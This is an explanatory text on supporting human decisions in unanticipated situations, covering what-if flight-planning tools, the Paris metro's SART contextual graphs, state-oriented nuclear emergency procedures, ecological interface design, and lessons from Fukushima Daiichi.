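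### Asking what would happen

A program can calculate the consequences of a user's idea without proposing or criticising anything. In this what-if exploration, the user diagnoses the situation and chooses which actions to consider, and the program helps with look-ahead. The program needs a model of how actions lead to results, but not a list of states with an answer for each.

One pilot in the flight-planning experiment used the program well. His flight from Portland was heading for a line of thunderstorms that reached 37,000 feet, and his aircraft could climb only to 33,000. He sketched a route to the north, which the program calculated would save time and fuel over the original. While sketching another to the south, he reasoned that the storm could move further south than forecast, so he widened the detour. The program showed that this route was much longer, and he chose the northern one.

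The program could not represent a pilot's doubt about the forecast, but the pilot could allow for it by changing the route. Layton and colleagues designed the tools for questions such as how deviating north instead of south would affect the remaining fuel. A pilot could also ask which route the program would find if he accepted light turbulence.

The calculations still depend on the program's assumptions. One published example of the display shows two routes that would leave 13,054 and 12,786 pounds of fuel on arrival. An unexpected wind could easily reverse this 2% difference, yet the display gives both figures to the nearest pound. A user who has misdiagnosed the situation may also never ask the question that would reveal the mistake. For example, a crew wrongly convinced that the right engine has failed will explore how far the aircraft can fly on the left one.

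More recent work has tried to help people before they have a definite question. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied 32 professional pilots choosing where to divert a flight. It compared recommendations with continuous support, which assists pilots throughout the decision. A pilot given a recommendation reasons backwards from it to check it. Continuous support let pilots reason forwards from the situation and helped them think beyond the system's limits. Pilots decided faster when they had both kinds of help, although the combination could disrupt their forward reasoning. Their comments suggested that designers should aim to help pilots gather information quickly.

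### Learning from departures in the Paris metro

Controllers of subway lines have to think ahead in a similar way, and a French project built decision support around how they actually did it. It grew partly out of four explanations that Brézillon and Pomerol gave in 1996 for the failure of many knowledge-based systems, the family of programs that includes expert systems:

- Designers treated the program as an oracle and the user as a novice, so the program could not draw on the user's experience when an unexpected problem came up.
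- The programs applied their knowledge wrongly, because designers had asked experts for their solutions and not for the circumstances that led to them.
- No program could have all the knowledge it needed from the start, so it had to acquire more during use.
- The programs could not give relevant explanations, because they did not know why the user was asking.

These explanations fit the evidence from the technicians and the flight planners, but they are a diagnosis of the field, not a count of failed projects. Brézillon and Pomerol drew from them the idea of an assistant that suggests and argues for alternatives but leaves the decision to the user. Brézillon justifies the unequal roles by noting that only the user is responsible for the result.

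The Paris subway company already had procedures for most kinds of incident. Brézillon explains in *Representation of procedures and practices in contextual graphs* that the company had built them from its staff's experience since 1900, but had removed most of the circumstances of each incident to make the procedures general. The controllers adapted them, and there were almost as many practices as controllers. They did this because a procedure might not fit the incident, and because someone absorbed in following it might notice an important fact too late.

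The project's program, SART, stores both the procedures and the departures from them in contextual graphs. A contextual graph is a diagram of actions in order, which forks wherever the right action depends on some circumstance and rejoins where the actions are the same again. When a passenger falls ill, for example, the first fork could be whether the train is in a tunnel. If it is, the driver continues to the next station, and if it is at a platform, the driver keeps it there. The branches then rejoin, because the driver needs to get help to the passenger in both cases.

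Suppose a controller sends such a train past the next station because that station is full of smoke. This action isn't in the graph. The controller explains the reason, and the program adds a fork for whether the next station is usable, with the usual action on one branch and the new action on the other. The next time a passenger falls ill on the way to a closed station, the graph will already include that state.

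Rejoining the branches keeps the graph small. In an ordinary decision tree, where branches never rejoin, ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 2^10, or 1,024, endings. A contextual graph needs ten forks with 20 branches, provided each circumstance affects only one step. If smoke in the station also changes how rescuers should reach the passenger, the branches can't rejoin until after that step.

SART was also intended to simulate traffic on the line. A controller could change the model, for instance by closing a station, and compare ways of handling an incident before choosing one. The simulation can help with an incident that nobody has recorded, provided the controller knows what to change in the model.

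Recording departures can add bad practices to the program. Brézillon observes that people judge their unwritten rules more by the result than by how they reached it. If a shortcut has a 5% chance of causing harm each time, a controller who uses it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing any (0.95 to the power of ten), and may record it as good practice. The controller may also record the wrong reason. For example, a controller might report that the station was full of smoke when the deciding factor was that its staff had left, and the new fork would then miss a station that is free of smoke but unstaffed. Someone other than the controller should therefore review each departure before the program offers it to colleagues.

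## Procedures and displays that do not require naming the event

The Paris program could add a state to its graph only after a controller had encountered and explained it. Designers can also prepare for events that nobody has encountered, by describing the situation with a few quantities that matter whatever the cause. A first-aider, for example, checks whether a collapsed man is breathing and, if he isn't, breathes for him before anyone knows why he fell. Nuclear engineers rewrote their emergency procedures along these lines after Three Mile Island, and researchers at a Danish nuclear laboratory developed a related idea for displays.

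### From events to safety functions

Before 1979, operators in an emergency had to identify the event, such as a burst steam pipe, and then open the matching procedure. ASNR's *La conduite incidentelle et accidentelle*, a history by the French nuclear safety authority, explains why this was inadequate. Each procedure covered one initiating event, and a few later ones covered the complete loss of a system and its backups. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island combined several failures, including an operator error. If every such combination had its own procedure, operators could not have picked the right one in time. Operators who picked the wrong procedure also had no instructions for returning to the diagnosis when the plant stopped behaving as expected.

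In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required reactor owners to reanalyse accidents, this time with several failures and operator errors occurring together, and to write new guidelines from the results. In its August 1982 guidance, quoted in its *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages*, the NRC asked for procedures that cover "a broad range of accidents and multiple equipment failures".

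Operators following a symptom-based procedure act on readings, such as a falling water level. Those following a function-based procedure check a few safety functions, such as removing heat from the core, and restore any that is failing. The owners of American boiling-water reactors chose symptom-based procedures. According to Nuclear Engineering International, these procedures aren't limited to the events in risk calculations, so they also apply to sequences with a very small calculated probability.

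Two manufacturers of pressurised-water reactors, Combustion Engineering and Westinghouse, combined procedures for particular events with checks on functions. In a Westinghouse plant, someone in the control room repeatedly checks six functions in a fixed order and gives each a colour from green to red. A red function takes priority over whatever procedure the crew is following. The crew can therefore begin with a diagnosis and still recover if that diagnosis is wrong.

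In France, the operator EDF and the reactor builder Framatome went further. They began discussing their state-oriented approach (*approche par états*) with the safety authorities in 1984. They argued that accidents can unfold in too many ways to list, but that engineers can list the possible states of the reactor's chain reaction, cooling and containment. The approach uses six functions:

- whether the chain reaction has stopped
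- how much water the reactor's cooling circuit holds
- whether that circuit is getting rid of the heat the fuel still produces
- whether the steam generators are intact
- how much water the steam generators hold
- whether the containment building is intact

The crew checks these functions, picks the strategy for the state it finds, acts, and checks again. It doesn't need to know how the plant got there. The French engineers were claiming that these functions contain everything about the past that still matters, which is a strong claim, since even the thermostat needed some history to choose the right action. The engineers kept a little history by including rates of change, such as how fast the pressure is falling.

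### Counting the states

Suppose each function can be normal, degraded or lost. This is simpler than the real procedures, but it shows the gain. Six functions then have 3^6, or 729, possible states.

Suppose the plant has 1,000 parts that can fail. Two of them can fail together in 499,500 ways, and three in about 166 million ways, not counting operators' mistakes. Each of these combinations leaves the plant in one of the 729 states. Failures that nobody has thought of also leave it in one of these states, as long as any harm they do shows up in the six functions.

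Operators don't need 729 procedures either. If they always deal with the most urgent function first, twelve are enough, two for each function: one for when it is degraded and one for when it is lost. The French grouping is coarser still, and ASNR lists eight strategies for a reactor not yet connected to its ordinary shutdown cooling system. They range from returning to normal conditions, through cooling the reactor at up to 56 °C an hour, to getting water into the core by any available means.

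How much these procedures help depends on which variables they use. One of the French measures is the margin to boiling, the boiling point of water at the current pressure minus its actual temperature. At 155 bar, a normal pressure for these reactors, water boils at about 345 °C, so water at 320 °C has a margin of 25 °C. If a leak lets the pressure fall to 80 bar, the boiling point drops to 295 °C, and water at 290 °C has a margin of only 5 °C. In the first French version, operators abandoned their event procedure if the margin fell below 10 °C while emergency injection was unavailable. They could do this without finding the leak or relying on the water level in the pressuriser, which had misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

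### What the grouping costs

For each state, EDF and Framatome looked for actions that would help whichever event had caused it, without making later steps harder. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an American report on the new guidelines, raises the concern that quite different accidents can share symptoms.

For example, water may leave the reactor's cooling circuit through a broken pipe in the containment building or through a broken tube inside a steam generator. Adding water helps in both cases. But with a broken tube, the crew also has to isolate that steam generator and lower the pressure, or radioactive water will keep flowing into it and may escape outside. A list that included only "low water" would treat the two accidents as the same state. The French list separates them because it also includes the condition of the steam generators, and somebody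 had to know about broken tubes to include that.

State procedures may also slow the response to familiar events. A crew that recognises a broken tube can go straight to the steps for it, while a crew that works through six functions takes longer to reach them. Suppose a crew using event procedures has a 1% chance of serious damage if it identifies the event correctly and a 30% chance if it doesn't, while a crew using state procedures has a 2% chance in every case. With these invented figures, state procedures are safer overall if crews misidentify more than about 3.4% of events.

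A plant can get some of the advantages of both event procedures and state checks by using them together. In the first French version, the crew followed its event procedure while a safety engineer repeatedly went through the state checks. Usually the checks only confirmed, a little later, what the crew was already doing. But the engineer worked from the readings, not the crew's diagnosis, so he might catch the kind of mistake that the crews in Woods's simulator study never caught on their own.

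From 1990, EDF introduced wider versions of the state-oriented approach at its new reactors, and the approach eventually absorbed most of the event procedures. The older 900-megawatt reactors received these versions only in the late 1990s, after engineers had fitted an instrument to measure the water level in the reactor vessel. Before that, designers had to merge states that the operators could not tell apart.

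The approach also does not extend to severe accidents. In its safety documents for the EPR, a newer type of reactor, EDF Energy handles these separately from the emergency procedures, which are based on the plant's state. At Flamanville 3, an EPR in France, a program guides the operators through the emergency procedures. Part of the diagnosis has thus become a programmed decision, although the list of plant states is far shorter than a list of events would be.

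### A broken balance

Even a state-oriented procedure contains actions that designers chose beforehand. A display can instead help the operator see what is wrong and leave the choice of action to him. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, proposed a way to do this for events that operators have not met and designers have not anticipated. They objected to the usual method of planning a control room, which is to pick a set of events and work out what information each requires. That method can't provide for an event outside the set.

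Vicente and Rasmussen start instead from the relations between quantities that hold when the plant is working normally. The plant's design and the laws of physics impose these relations, called constraints, and a fault breaks at least one of them.

Take a water tank with 10 litres a second flowing in and 7 flowing out. The relation is

inflow − outflow = rate of change of the contents

so the tank should be gaining 3 litres a second. If its floor area is 2 square metres, the level should rise by 9 centimetres a minute. If the level stays steady, 3 litres a second are missing. Each reading may be within its normal range, so no alarm sounds. But a display could draw the inflow and outflow as two bars and join their ends with a line, whose slope shows how fast the level should be moving. A sloping line beside a motionless level reveals the fault, even if no designer listed a leak as a possible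 state. A prototype described in *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* (2025) does something similar for a cooling system, showing the supply of water, the demand and the difference between them.

The operator can't identify the fault from the broken balance alone. The tank may be leaking, the level gauge may be stuck, or the inflow meter may read 10 when the real flow is 7. To tell which, the operator needs a second relation. If the water comes from another tank that is losing 10 litres a second, the inflow meter is probably right. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that Davis's circuit program used the same method, but with their displays a person diagnoses the fault.

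To decide what a display should contain, they describe the plant at five levels:

| Level | In the tank example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply a boiler with 7 litres a second |
| Flows of mass and energy | Inflow minus outflow equals the change in contents |
| General functions | Storing and pumping water |
| Parts and connections | Tank, pump, valves and pipes, with their settings |
| Appearance and location | What the parts look like and where they are |

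An operator can start at the top, find that the boiler's supply is in danger, and then look only at the parts that serve it.

Vicente and Rasmussen prefer shapes to columns of figures because people take in shapes quickly. They cite the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the spread of the arithmetic answers was more than ten times as wide as the spread of the answers by eye.

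The method depends heavily on instruments. Every variable in a broken relation has to be on the display. Nobody knows which relation will break, so designers have to include every variable that bears on the plant's goals. Measurement errors can also hide small faults. If each flow meter in the example may be wrong by 2%, the calculated difference of 3 litres a second may be wrong by up to 0.34 litres a second. A leak of 0.1 litres a second would not stand out, though it loses 360 litres an hour.

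### Trials with operators

Catherine Burns and colleagues (2008) tested such displays with professional nuclear operators, in scenarios that the plant's designers had anticipated and in others they had not, and reported the results on the crews' situation awareness. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports the crews' performance in the same experiment.

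Six licensed crews each worked through six scenarios in a full simulator of their own type of plant. The plant's procedures could resolve only three of the scenarios. The crews used three kinds of display: a computer version of the original wall panels, an improved version with some graphs, and ecological displays. An expert awarded up to 3 points for each of a series of actions, and scored the minutes before the first alarm separately from the half hour or so after it. The researchers then removed the effect of workload statistically.

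| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures apply | Little difference | Little difference |
| Procedures don't apply | Ecological displays better | Little difference |

If the displays had made no difference, a pattern this uneven would have arisen about 2% of the time (F(2, 9) = 6.08). The pattern accounted for 12% of the variation in the scores. Averaged over all four situations, the choice of display had no reliable effect.

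The result fits the tank example, because a balance can break before any single reading reaches its alarm limit. But the researchers had also expected the ecological displays to help crews deal with an unanticipated fault after the alarm, and found no such benefit. Each display had only six scores in each situation, and these covered only the operator in each crew who ran the turbine side of the plant. The crews had only about seven hours of training for the experiment, so longer practice might have made the new displays more useful. The experts had also worked out the best responses in advance, which they could not do for a fault nobody had imagined.

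Burns and colleagues found that crews had better situation awareness with the ecological displays only in the scenarios without a usable procedure. In *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Kwok (2007) analysed what appears to be the same experiment using three measures of awareness and found that crews did about as well with ecological displays as with traditional ones. The evidence for better awareness is therefore weaker than the evidence for earlier detection.

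Other trials have tested the effect of poor data. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually added random error to some of the sensors in a simulated system of heated water tanks. People with the ecological display reached their targets faster at every level of error. Missing instruments may be a bigger problem than inaccurate ones. In an experiment comparing full with minimal instrumentation, people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display and full instrumentation, but how much the display helped depended on the instruments.

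*Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* reports that Anokhin and colleagues' ecological display for nuclear operators reduced errors, reaction times and workload. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, however, notes that work in other fields has raised several usability concerns. In cockpit experiments, for instance, displays that clearly show the aircraft's limits have sometimes led pilots to fly closer to those limits.

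### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators, the switchgear and, at reactors 1 and 2, the batteries for the instruments, leaving the control panels dark.

The state of reactor 1 was simple in terms of safety functions. The chain reaction had stopped, but almost nothing was removing the remaining heat. The standard response, getting water into the core by any means, was right whether the cause was a tsunami or anything else, so grouping events by function worked. But the operators had no readings to identify the state, and most of the pumps and valves they needed had no power.

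Reactor 1 had an emergency condenser that could cool it without pumps. The designers made the condenser's valves close if the circuit for detecting burst pipes lost power, because they considered this the safe default. When the flood cut the power, the circuit signalled the valves to close although no pipe had burst. The site's emergency managers believed for hours that the condenser was still working.

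Workers took batteries from cars and connected them to the instruments. At about 9.20 that evening, the gauge for reactor 1 showed the water level 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. Forty minutes later it showed 55 centimetres. Later analyses indicate that much of the fuel was already uncovered and melting.

The gauge compares the water in the reactor with a reference column that is supposed to stay full. If heat boils away 3 metres of that column, the gauge reads about 3 metres too high. After workers recalibrated it in May, it showed the water more than 5 metres below the top of the fuel, which was originally only about 4 metres long.

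A check of the water balance could have exposed the false reading. An hour after shutdown, the fuel in reactor 1 was producing roughly 18 megawatts of heat, enough to boil about 40 tonnes of water an hour. Nobody was pumping water in, so the level could hardly have been rising. An ecological display might have made this obvious, but it would have lost power along with everything else.

The American procedures for boiling-water reactors provide for missing readings. If the crew can't determine the water level, it floods the reactor, because too much water does less harm than too little. "Level unknown" is therefore a state with its own stored action. But the crew still needs a working pump, and it won't flood the reactor if it believes an incorrect reading.

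### Equipment for no particular accident

After the accident, regulators concentrated more on what a plant might lose and less on how. GSIEN, a French association of scientists critical of the nuclear industry, quotes the national regulator's instruction to assume that a plant loses its lines of defence one after another, however improbable that is. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency also covered instruments, equipment and supplies for long emergencies in its review of accident management (NEA, 2014).

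In March 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool and their containment intact without any of their usual sources of alternating current, whatever external event had disabled them. The industry's answer, called FLEX, has three stages. The crew first relies on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, and then connects portable pumps and generators kept on the site. Plants store spare equipment in protected places and can connect it at more than one point. In the third stage, the crew receives more equipment from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which can send it within 24 hours. EDF set up a rapid-response force in France with a similar deadline.

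A portable pump, like a function-based procedure, is useful because it is not tied to a particular event. It can supply water to a reactor, a steam generator or a pool of used fuel, whether a flood, a fire or an earthquake disabled the fixed pump.

The American plans also include ways to read essential instruments without the plant's normal power. The NRC ordered plants to install reliable water-level gauges in their fuel pools. During the Fukushima accident, American officials had feared that the pool at reactor 4 was dry, but it still held enough water to cover the fuel.

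The crews at Fukushima had already improvised in this way. They pumped water into the reactors with fire engines the company had bought for fighting fires, but much of the water ran off through other pipes. On 12 March, a hydrogen explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables that workers had just laid from a mobile generator. FLEX crews have equipment and connections meant for the job, but they also have to finish before the batteries run down. If the batteries last eight hours and debris doubles the time needed to connect a generator from six hours to twelve, the control room will have no readings for four hours.
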